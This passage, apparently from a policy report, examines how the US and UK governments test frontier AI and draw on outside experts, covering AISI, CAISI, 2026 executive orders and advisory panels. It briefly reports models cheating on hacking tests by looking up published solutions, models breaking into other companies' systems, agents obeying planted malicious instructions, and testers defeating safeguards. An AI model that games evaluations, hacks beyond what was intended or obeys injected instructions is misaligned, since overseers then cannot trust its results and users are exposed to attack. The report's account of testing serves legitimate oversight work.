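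Neither sort of hire gives an intelligence agency an AI expert. Most of these recruits know about security and have moved from government to industry. They may help an agency reach the right person at a company, but the government loses their scarce skills. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a security firm, told Reuters that demand for people with this experience exceeded supply. If a company offers a counterintelligence officer $300,000, an agency can't match it under the ordinary federal pay scale.

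In a move the other way, the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives, including OpenAI's chief product officer, as part-time lieutenant colonels in June 2025. But a company's defence contract doesn't mean that the people who train its models hold clearances or have ever spoken to an intelligence analyst, and there are no public figures on how many have. Matheny's phrase is out of date for the leading AI companies, though it may still hold for most of their researchers. In biotechnology, the commission found in 2025 that even some of the government's own experts had been kept out.

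## How have governments tried to test frontier AI themselves?

Britain and the United States have both tried to depend less on AI companies by hiring their own testers. Both launched testing institutes in the same week of November 2023. The British institute grew into a well-staffed research organisation, but by November 2026 the American one had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its results.

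### Two institutes

UK AISI began as a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government set up in April 2023 with £100 million. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that June, the responsible department had one full-time frontier AI researcher. His recruits from universities and leading AI companies included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The taskforce was part of the civilian science department, but the director of GCHQ sat on its advisory board, which linked it to the intelligence agencies from the start.

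The Commerce Department put the American institute inside NIST, a standards laboratory that has long worked with industry and doesn't regulate it. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered one young researcher a package that averaged about six times the American center's budget per year.

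| | UK AISI | CAISI (CAISSI since autumn 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Annual budget | Roughly $80 million | $10 million |
| Technical staff | More than 100 by 2025 | A much smaller team, with departures in 2026 |
| Top advertised or permitted pay | £145,000 in 2025 | Just under $200,000 for most federal posts |
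| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers |

Budget explains the British team's larger size better than pay does. A hundred people on $150,000 each would cost $15 million before any spending on computing time, so CAISI could not have afforded a team of that size at any plausible salary. UK AISI pays an allowance for technical skill that can more than double the ordinary civil-service salary, but the total is still close to the American federal limit. Its adverts have also asked for only a basic background check at first, with higher clearance for some posts, so new recruits can start on unclassified work without a long wait.

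At first, neither institute had reliable access to unreleased models. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, companies promised to let governments test their models, but Politico reported the next April that only Google DeepMind had given the British institute anything like pre-release access. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024. That November, the two institutes published the results of their first joint test, which examined a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

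CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and a spokesperson said it had updated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Within days, the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website, The Next Web reported in *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an industry newsletter's account, adds that the administration did not disclose the agreements' terms. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long CAISI has with a model, whether it sees the developer's own records, or what a developer must do if CAISI finds a problem.

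The British institute has published more. It released Inspect, free software for running AI tests, in May 2024. In December 2025 it reported on two years of tests on more than 30 models. Its cyber ranges have since become a standard measure of what a new model can do.

CAISI has concentrated on guidance and on comparing American models with Chinese ones. NIST lists CAISI's publications on the statistics of model evaluation and on monitoring models after release, as well as an agreement to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI that federal agencies buy. In September 2025 CAISI found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted where the agents would encounter them. CAISI, a small civilian office, had started to publish the comparisons for AI that Rice and Zegart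 found missing at the spy agencies.

### What happens before a release

Government testers who get a new model before its release also ask for a version with the safeguards switched off. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it mostly measures the refusals. The version without safeguards shows what somebody could do after defeating or removing them.

They then try to get the model's best performance by giving it suitable tools and enough time, and by rewriting its instructions. This is the step that depends most on machine-learning skill.

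The testers also have to run each task many times. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p*, the chance that it fails all of *n* independent attempts is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

A model that can break into a network one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time. Testers would need 29 attempts to bring that chance below 5%, and an attacker with a few hundred dollars could keep trying.

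Testers also have to read what the model did, because automatic scores can be wrong. CAISI's staff have written about models that cheat on tests, for example by looking up a published solution to a hacking exercise instead of doing the hacking. An automatic score would count this as a success. A fault in the test software can cause the opposite error by stopping a capable model from finishing.

Specialists test a model's safeguards separately, by trying to make the public version answer questions it should refuse. UK AISI reported in December 2025 that its experts needed about ten minutes to defeat the biological safeguards of one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent that, used together, could let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them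 within one business day. Companies agree to such tests partly because they directly improve the product.

Testers need more than machine-learning skill to judge how much a result matters. If a model found a flaw in software that controls pumps, a civilian tester would record it as one more flaw, but an NSA officer might know that a foreign intelligence service was already looking for a way into the same pumps. Anthropic needed government weapons specialists for its nuclear classifier for much the same reason. A weapons specialist working alone could also misjudge a model by typing a question into the public version, getting a refusal and concluding that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Machine-learning and national security specialists therefore have to work on the same test, preferably in the same room.

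Governments also have to start building tests before they receive the model, because a test like Zero Energy takes months to build and no developer is likely to delay a release that long.

### The Pentagon and its supplier

At the start of 2026, American officials were in a dispute with Anthropic over how the Pentagon could use Claude, the company's AI model. Anthropic was one of the four developers with large Defense Department contracts, and Claude was the first frontier model to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses, and the company refused.

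In February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. The designation is mainly meant to keep out suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage American systems. President Trump also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon six months to do so. The grace period is hard to reconcile with the label, because a department that feared sabotage would be unlikely to keep the software for half a year. It also suggests that the Pentagon could not easily replace the software.

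Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and a federal judge concluded that it was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center. OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

The Pentagon reasonably argued that elected officials and the law decide how American forces fight, and that a commander can't have a supplier object in the middle of an operation. But Anthropic's refusal over autonomous weapons rested partly on a technical judgement that current models were too unreliable to choose targets alone. A department with strong testers of its own could have examined that claim, then published evidence against it or quietly accepted it. The Pentagon could also have let the contract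 lapse and bought from a competitor. Instead it chose a penalty that would have damaged Anthropic's business with other defence contractors, which showed every developer what could follow from a disagreement with a security agency.

### From Mythos to an executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic produced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding software flaws that the company withheld it from general release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes it as the first model to cause panic in Washington. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it, so officials could not treat the problem as limited to one company. The Trump administration had promised on its first day to free AI from government constraints, but 15 months later it was preparing to inspect new models before release.

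CAISI was in no condition to take the lead. Its new director, the AI researcher Collin Burns, lost the job that same month, four days after starting. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote that many people believed the reason was the administration's hostility to Anthropic, Burns's former employer, but he offered no proof (Khanna, 2026). The episode still illustrates a difficulty with hiring from a tiny industry. Most people qualified to run a testing body have worked for one of a few companies, so an administration that distrusts one of those companies rules out many of the candidates.

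Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI that spring, according to the Reuters summary of a report by The Information. They were Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

Officials then argued about whether Commerce or the security agencies should review models. In late May the White House had an order almost ready and had invited AI executives to watch the President sign it, but abruptly postponed the signing. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reported that the version Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical. However, the final order gave the government up to 30 days of early access to a model, down from 90 in earlier drafts, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported.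 The Brennan Center cites media reports that David Sacks, who had left his post as the President's AI adviser in March, helped persuade Trump to wait and dropped his opposition once the period was shortened.

The text, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), largely settled the argument in favour of the security agencies:

- The Treasury Department forms a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. It also shares responsibility for the testing framework.
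- The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, helps to design a classified test of models' cyber abilities and tells civilian agencies how to strengthen their defences.
- The Commerce Department, through NIST, is one of the bodies that the other three must consult.

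Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using its framework to create a licensing requirement. The 30 days end when a developer shares a model with other trusted partners, which may be well before it goes on public sale. So the government could have a head start of more than 30 days over the public.

The biggest gap is that the classified test covers only cyber abilities. Officials wrote the order after Mythos had frightened them about hacking. NIST also gives CAISI the job of evaluating biological and chemical risks, but the order created no counterpart for that work among the security agencies.

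The division of labour also relied on weakened agencies. According to the Brennan Center, CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and had lacked a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. The NSA had escaped deep cuts but had lost its leadership in a political purge in 2025. The Treasury knows a great deal about attacks on banks, but the analysis argues that it lacks the expertise to lead the whole government's response to AI. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so Anthropic was now supposed to offer its unreleased models to the department that had just tried to blacklist it.

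### CAISI stops publishing

A week after the order, *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story as a fight over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public gets to see.

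Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about the report on 26 June. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise in cybersecurity and did not ask the White House to take the work away from it. He wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, with CAISI publishing what it could. He argued mainly that CAISI's work was useful. American researchers build on its findings, and its evaluations of DeepSeek had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models they might otherwise have adopted.

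The pause was partial at first. NIST still posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the newspaper's report. But in August Khanna asked why CAISI had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and in November ABC News still described the publishing as stopped. Neither the senator's letter nor the later coverage mentions a public explanation from the White House.

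### Nineteen days without two models

On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used export controls, a power the order hadn't mentioned, to direct Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, probably because a company with millions of users can't readily check each one's nationality.

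Another company had apparently warned the government that foreign adversaries could exploit a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws, according to the Brennan Center. Some observers suspected that the Pentagon feud had played a part, but the administration's allies denied it. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

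The officials may have been right about the danger. A loophole in a model with strong hacking abilities is a good reason to act quickly, and an agency may have had secret evidence that somebody was exploiting it. But the order had given agencies 60 days to design their test, and only ten had passed, so the decision can't have come out of that process. A well-prepared government would have reproduced the loophole, measured how much more an attacker could do with it than with other available models, and given the developer a short time to fix it before cutting off every customer. There is no public evidence that anyone in government did this.

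The effect on other companies may last longer than the ban. Lawfare points out that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and calls the arrangement a licensing system in practice. A developer can in theory ignore the voluntary framework, but since June it has known that the Commerce Department can take a product off the market over a weekend.

### A rulebook for participants

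The agencies nearly met their deadline for the voluntary framework, which was 1 August, 60 days after the order. On 4 August, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft went to Washington to review a draft. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it and would share the details only with companies that might take part. The White House finalised the framework that month but had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

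Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy. A company that doesn't know where the threshold is can't tell whether its next model will cross it, while a large competitor that was in the meeting can plan around it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of AI policy advocates, welcomed the administration's interest in safety but told the President that the framework had to be public.

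### The accord, the intelligence director and the auditors

During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September found that 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. On 29 September, the President signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

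The accord is one page long. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that it calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies agreed to have "independent auditors" assess whether their systems work as their designers intended, and to work to keep their models from hacking systems in unintended ways. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it and told reporters that it was only a start.

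An auditor who checks whether a system works as intended will miss some of what worries a security agency. A model built to write good software could be working as intended when it helps a foreign spy write better attack software. The accord also leaves the companies being audited to hire the auditors.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The force would consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). Its remit goes far beyond intelligence, as Clayton would now lead discussions of domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta,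 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). By then the administration was planning to have three senior CAISSI officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross. ABC News later cited two former officials as saying that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. NIST's director was running the center part-time.

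On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, another Reuters report, names SpaceX, which now owns xAI, among the six companies that met the officials. The companies are supposed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards follow in January. The accord remains nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026, quoting Semafor), so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law.

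### Who should lead the testing?

The best argument for having the NSA test frontier AI is that it knows how foreign hackers work and already has secure computers, staff with security clearances and a large budget. CAISI has little of any of these. A proposed pilot would also have the NSA share threat information with developers, which a civilian laboratory can't do on its own.

But the NSA attacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones. If a test shows that a model can find an unknown flaw in a common operating system, the agency has a reason to keep the flaw secret for its own use. Keeping it secret is risky because tools that exploit such flaws can leak. In 2017 hackers used a leaked tool, widely attributed to the NSA, to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The clearinghouse under the June order is meant to get flaws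 fixed, and the Treasury's leading role may help, since banks want their software repaired.

A civilian body can hire people who will never get a security clearance, including foreign researchers, and can exchange findings with foreign institutes. It can also cover biology, where the NSA has no special knowledge. A company with customers abroad can more easily admit to sharing its models with a standards laboratory than with the NSA, which intercepts communications.

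Civilian status doesn't guarantee independence, though. Some critics told the Associated Press that moving CAISSI closer to the White House could let officials alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others thought the move might bring it more attention and money. Both are plausible, and CAISSI was never very independent, because a president could reorganise it by asking its staff to report elsewhere.

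Britain's arrangement is the better model. UK AISI belongs to a civilian department, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, helped check the design of AISI's hardest cyber test. The intelligence specialists contribute what only they know, and the civilians run the test and publish the result. An American version would need far more than $10 million a year, and CAISI could not lead it on its present budget.

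### What to publish

Some secrecy is unavoidable. If test questions become public, they will soon end up in developers' training data, and a high score will then show only that the model was trained on the answers. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help attackers. Companies also share more information when they know competitors won't see it.

The White House could publish the framework's rules, including what developers are asked to do, who decides and how a company can object, while the NSA keeps the test itself classified. UK AISI does something similar when it reports how often a model completed a cyber range, how long it took and what the test left out, without revealing the solution.

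Publishing test results also makes it harder for officials to ignore testers, as they ignored the specialists who examined the Iraqi trailers. If CAISI's staff found something alarming in a favoured company's model, or nothing alarming in a disfavoured company's, the public would currently have no way to know. Publication lets outsiders find mistakes too. Federal crash testers publish their results, as ABC News notes, and a carmaker that thinks a test is unfair can dispute it publicly.

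### Access, authority and skill

The American government moved much faster on AI in 2026 than it did on DNA. It issued an executive order about eight weeks after the shock of Mythos and had a finished framework within five months. In 2023 no developer had a formal agreement to let a federal agency test a model before release, and now five do. This progress undercuts the idea that government can't keep pace with AI.

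Technical skill has improved much less, at least in the part of government that outsiders can see. The visible testing body lost two directors in a few months, and its budget is about the same as when it started, though the NSA may have excellent testers whose work is secret. The government's two most forceful acts, the Pentagon's designation and the export-control order, required lawyers and legal authority but hardly any knowledge of how the models work. A judge ruled against the designation, and the export-control order lasted 19 days.

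Britain has nearly the opposite problem. UK AISI can describe in detail what a new American model can do, but the companies that build the strongest models are mostly in California. If one stopped cooperating, British officials could do little, and their testers would have to wait for the public release.

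## How can outside specialists take part in security assessment?

No government can employ an expert on every technology that might threaten it, and many experts don't want a government job. Agencies therefore bring in outside specialists as well, for anything from an hour's conversation to a couple of years.

| Route | Time the specialist gives | Clearance | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
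| Standing group of advisers | Several weeks a year | Usually top secret | A technical puzzle that involves secret evidence |
| Reserve | A few days, when called | Obtained in advance | An unfamiliar object or claim |
| Secondment | Months to about two years | Top secret, secret or none | How a company or agency really works |
| Hiring at special pay | Several years | Usually top secret | Building and running tests |
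| Part-time military commission | About 15 days a year | Depends on the work | How to buy technology and recruit people |
| Unclassified consultation | Hours | None | What is feasible, and who is good at it |

### Standing groups of cleared advisers

JASON, an independent group of a few dozen scientists, has advised the US government since 1960. Most members are professors with security clearances, who traditionally spend several weeks each summer working on questions from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies. Members choose new members, so officials can't easily pack the group, but a sponsor can stop paying for it. The Pentagon ended its main contract with JASON in 2019, and the group survived because the agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal gave it a new one.

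JASON does best with a narrow question and good data. In 2006 it reviewed the weapons laboratories' research on ageing plutonium and agreed that the plutonium parts in most American warheads would last at least 100 years, which weakened the case for a large new factory to replace them. Its record on forecasting is worse. In January 2017 JASON told the Pentagon it saw no sign of a revolution in artificial general intelligence. Five months later, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. JASON's membership leans towards physics, and because it picks its own members, it may be slow to bring in people from a new field.

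The intelligence agencies have had science panels of their own. In 2005 the presidential commission on the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons recommended a standing group of biologists, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set up a Biological Sciences Experts Group. Its advice is secret, so outsiders can't tell how often analysts asked for it or followed it. American law generally requires federal advisory committees to have balanced membership and hold open meetings, but it exempts the CIA's committees and lets ODNI exempt its own on national security grounds.

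### The Havana syndrome panel

In late 2016, American officials in Havana began reporting sudden strange sounds or pressure in the head, followed by dizziness and headaches. Officials in other countries later reported hundreds of similar incidents. The government calls them anomalous health incidents, and most people call the illness Havana syndrome.

JASON examined the Cuban cases in 2018 and judged that crickets had most likely made the noise people recorded during several of them, but that didn't explain why anyone was ill. In 2020 a National Academies committee led by David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, found that pulsed radio waves were the most plausible explanation for some cases.

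The Director of National Intelligence and the deputy director of the CIA then set up a panel of scientists, doctors and engineers from inside and outside government, which Relman also led. Members of this Intelligence Community (IC) Experts Panel received dozens of briefings and more than 1,000 classified documents, and talked to people who had fallen ill. But they were not asked who might be responsible. ODNI (2023) released a redacted copy of their full report, dated September 2022, to a lawyer who had sued for it. In it, the panel says that it had no access to information about attribution and didn't discuss the possible causes of specific cases with the agencies.

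The panel concentrated on incidents with four features: a sudden sound or pressure, sometimes in only one ear; other symptoms, such as vertigo, at almost the same time; a strong sense of location or direction; and no known medical or environmental explanation. It then checked each possible cause in five steps:

1. Could someone conceal a source that was strong enough?
2. Could the energy or substance reach a person?
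3. Could it get into the body?
4. Could it have a biological effect there?
5. Would that effect produce the reported symptoms?

The panel called a cause plausible if every member agreed that at least some credible evidence supported all five steps and nothing else ruled the cause out. Pulsed radio waves met this standard, as did ultrasound, but only from close by, because it travels poorly through air and walls. Ionising radiation, audible sound and chemical agents did not meet it. The panel thought stress and other psychological factors might explain some incidents, but not the ones with all four features.

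The physicists' contribution is clearest on the question of power. In one of the panel's examples, a beam strong enough to injure the brain at 50 metres would need about 10 megawatts. A device producing that much power continuously would be too large to hide in a van, but one that fires ten pulses a second, each lasting a millionth of a second, is on for only a hundred-thousandth of the time, so its average power is about 100 watts. (The panel gives 1 watt, apparently by mistake, but its argument still holds.) The doctors noticed that in the few patients tested early, levels of proteins that leak from damaged nerve cells had risen and then fallen. They recommended taking blood within hours of an incident, which is useful whatever the cause.

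"Plausible" was still a weak claim. If each of the five steps had an independent 50% chance of working in practice, all five would work about 3% of the time (0.5^5). The panel itself pointed to a lack of systematic research on how such signals affect people.

The agencies had a different question to answer, which was whether a foreign government had caused the incidents. In January 2022 the CIA shared an interim finding that adversaries were not running a sustained worldwide campaign, though it was still investigating some cases, according to ODNI's *Complementary Efforts on Anomalous Health Incidents*. In the National Intelligence Council's fuller joint judgement, *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents* (2023), five agencies called foreign responsibility "very unlikely", and two called it "unlikely", with low confidence. Investigators had looked for suspicious people near the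 sites and for patterns among those affected. In some key cases they had comprehensive information about the location and still found no sign of an adversary.

Both sides relied partly on outside scientists with security clearances. The two doubtful agencies cited the expert panel for their view that radio waves could be the cause, while the majority cited JASON, which had reviewed early data from a National Institutes of Health (NIH) study and found no consistent set of injuries.

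The panel and the majority didn't contradict each other, because a weapon can be physically possible without anyone having used it. But the scientists who understood the physics best never saw the evidence about foreign governments. Withholding it kept the agencies' opinion from influencing the panel. The panel could have stayed independent by finishing its report before questioning the analysts about attribution, and those questions might have exposed weak reasoning on either side. The second study was also a weaker check on the first because Relman led both.

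In January 2025 two agencies moved further from the majority, according to the National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025). One saw a "roughly even chance" that a foreign actor had used a new weapon on a small number of people. The other saw the same chance that someone had developed such a weapon, but thought it was unlikely to have been used in these incidents. Both agencies changed their judgments because of new intelligence about foreign weapons research, but still had low confidence in them.

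Tulsi Gabbard withdrew both assessments in June 2026, shortly before she left office as Director of National Intelligence. Her office alleged in a memo that they left out relevant intelligence, suppressed alternative analysis and relied on an ethically flawed medical study, according to Lillis in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about ‘Havana Syndrome’*. The last complaint had some basis, because NIH had stopped its study in 2024 after finding that people outside NIH had pressured some patients to take part. Rick Crawford, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, which Matheny had addressed, went further and called the work "deliberately manufactured" in the committee's *Chairman Crawford Statement on Director Gabbard’s Recall of the Flawed Intelligence Community* (2026).

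In a December report, the House Intelligence Committee (2026) accused the CIA of involving itself in the NIH findings and then covering this up. NIH's director announced an investigation. Silverman (2026) points out in *What the House report says about Havana Syndrome* that the committee didn't determine what caused the incidents or whether a foreign government was responsible.

If the committee is right, agency staff helped shape outside research that analysts then cited as independent. That would be worse than ignoring the panel, but it wouldn't be evidence of an attack. The cause remains unknown ten years after the first reports. The panel made the radio-wave theory precise enough to test, but it wasn't allowed to see enough evidence to settle whether the theory was true.

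### A reserve of hundreds

Convening a panel takes months, whereas the large reserve of private-sector experts that Matheny proposed would let an agency call someone who already has a security clearance. The reserve would also be more likely than a small panel to include an expert in an unexpected subject, such as bee biology, which the government needed soon after 1980.

If 300 people each gave five days a year, such a reserve would provide only 1,500 working days, about as many as seven full-time employees. Members would also have to travel to a secure room to read anything secret, so the reserve would be best for short, difficult questions that the permanent staff had already prepared.

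There is no public record of a reserve that size in operation. The closest detailed plan is the biotechnology commission's *Equip the U.S. Government with Necessary Biotechnology Resources and Expertise*, which proposed that agencies keep a "bench" of cleared outside experts, including former federal staff when possible. The government has already paid to investigate former staff, and it wastes that money if their clearances lapse when they leave. Congress took up part of this idea in the intelligence act for 2026. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* describes a review of whether people who had left intelligence jobs within the previous five years could keep their access to classified information. The review was due about four months after the act became law in December 2025.

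Former government staff know how agencies work, and those who have retired don't depend on a technology company for their income. But their knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly, and anyone who left the field five years ago did so before ChatGPT was released. Former staff who now work for an AI developer are up to date, but they have a reason to favour their employer.

The burdens of a high clearance make academics hard to recruit. The National Academies' *Improving the Intelligence Community's Leveraging of the Full Science and Technology Ecosystem* (2022) warned that the clearances usual in intelligence often took 18 months or more. Holders must also submit relevant writing for review before publishing it, for the rest of their lives. This is a serious drawback for a young researcher who needs to publish before a rival does. It isn't clear how much harm these reviews prevent. The 2026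 act's negotiators asked four agencies to report the five most damaging items that reviewers had caught in five years.

The citizenship requirement rules out more people than the delay does. Immigrants won 40 of the 104 Nobel prizes that Americans received in chemistry, medicine and physics between 2000 and the National Academies study, and many potential future winners aren't citizens yet. Agencies can give non-citizens limited access when they need a rare skill, though normally not to top-secret material. They have been more flexible in an emergency, as in 1942, when Enrico Fermi ran the first nuclear reactor for the American bomb project while still an Italian citizen.

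The Defense Science Study Group, a much smaller programme that introduces promising young academics to military problems, suggests how slowly trust can grow. The National Academies say it has helped to build lasting relationships, but in 35 years it involved only a little over 200 people, or about six a year. At that rate, a reserve of 300 would take about 50 years to fill.

### Secondments in both directions

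A secondment gives a specialist time to learn things that nobody would think to put in a briefing, such as which evidence analysts distrust and why. It also suits questions that change as the work goes on. The usual American arrangement for university staff lets the university hold the person's job open and sometimes pay part of the salary. The CIA announced a fellowship for outside technologists in October 2021.

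Security clearance is a particular obstacle for outside specialists, because an 18-month wait is nearly as long as a two-year posting. The National Academies committee therefore suggested offering some posts that require only a secret clearance, which is often quicker to get, and others that require none. It also wanted a network of academics who would each spend perhaps two years inside an agency, train its officers and then continue to advise it.

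Since 2017, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has borrowed part-time staff from companies through a scheme called Industry 100. Their employers keep paying them, which keeps the government's costs down, and some come in for only a day or so a month. The companies benefit because their staff come back knowing more about current attacks.

Agencies can also send their own employees to work at technology companies and bring the experience back. A bill for 2027 would create a fellowship for this, named after the former senator Ben Sasse, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Fellows would already have clearances, so they could start quickly. A year among engineers would also be a good way to gain interactional expertise.

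The obvious risk is that the fellow wants a job at the company, which could affect their judgement. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners approved more applications from firms that later hired them. An intelligence officer who hopes to join an AI developer might likewise scrutinise its safety claims less closely without noticing.

An agency could bar returning fellows from assessing their host company for a year or two, but that would waste some of what they had learned. It could also require them to stay in government for a while. The National Science Foundation's cybersecurity scholarships already require graduates to serve in government for as long as the scholarship lasted. Such a rule makes the agency more likely to benefit from the fellowship, though it may only postpone the temptation.

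### Hiring at special pay

A government needs some specialists on its own staff to build tests and run them every week. American agencies have several ways to avoid the slow ordinary hiring process. The biotechnology commission lists a direct-hire authority for scientists and engineers, a separate pay plan at the Energy Department, and a procedure in which working specialists help personnel staff judge applicants. The last is useful because a personnel officer may not be able to tell which of two virologists is better.

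DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and its intelligence counterpart, which Matheny once ran, have long used special hiring to bring in programme managers for a few years at a time. Short terms appeal to people who want to return to a laboratory, and the turnover keeps the agencies' knowledge fresh. Short terms suit assessment less well, because an analyst who follows one country's biologists gets better at it over many years.

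Legal authority to hire specialists doesn't guarantee that an agency will hire them quickly. In 2014 Congress let the Department of Homeland Security design its own system to hire and pay cybersecurity specialists, but the department didn't launch it until 2021. Agencies can also lose specialists soon after hiring them. The Biden administration recruited more than 200 AI specialists across the government, and many of them lost their jobs in early 2025, when the new administration dismissed recent hires because they had less legal protection than established staff.

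Specialists who do stay can lose touch with their field. Drawing on its members' experience, the National Academies committee described agency scientists who sit at the edge of conferences and hardly speak. Some wear name tags that give their employer only as "U.S. Government", so other attendees can tell they work for an intelligence agency. The committee recommended that agencies send their scientists to give talks, pay for the travel, and reward staff who invite outside researchers in. This would cost little, and it may do more for an agency's expertise than raising salaries in a field that changes as fast as AI.

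### Executives in uniform

Four senior technology executives joined the Army Reserve in June 2025. Three worked for Meta, OpenAI and Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defence contracts, and the fourth had been OpenAI's head of research. They skipped most of the usual training and agreed to serve about 120 hours a year, or 15 working days, compared with about 39 days for an ordinary reservist.

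That is enough time to advise the Army on what to buy or how to recruit engineers, but not to assess a weapon or an AI model properly. There is little public evidence of what the four have achieved. The Army promised to keep them away from decisions that could benefit their employers. American law also makes it a crime for officials, including part-time ones, to work on a matter that affects their employer's finances without a waiver.

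Recusal of this kind works poorly in a small industry. An OpenAI executive shouldn't assess an OpenAI model, but OpenAI could also gain if the government judged a Google or Anthropic model unfavorably, and a rule for all frontier developers would affect it too. An executive who stepped aside from all three kinds of decision would have few AI questions left to advise on.

The other usual safeguard is disclosure, and experiments suggest it can backfire. In 2005 the researchers Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When they disclosed this incentive, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for the exaggeration.

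The best evidence on mixed panels comes from committees that advise the Food and Drug Administration on new medicines. A 2006 study of 221 meetings by Peter Lurie and colleagues found that excluding every member with a conflict of interest would not have changed any majority vote, though it would have made many margins less favourable to the drug. In 2014 Genevieve Pham-Kanter reported that members with financial ties only to the company seeking approval voted for its drug about 63% of the time, compared with 52% for members in general. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias.

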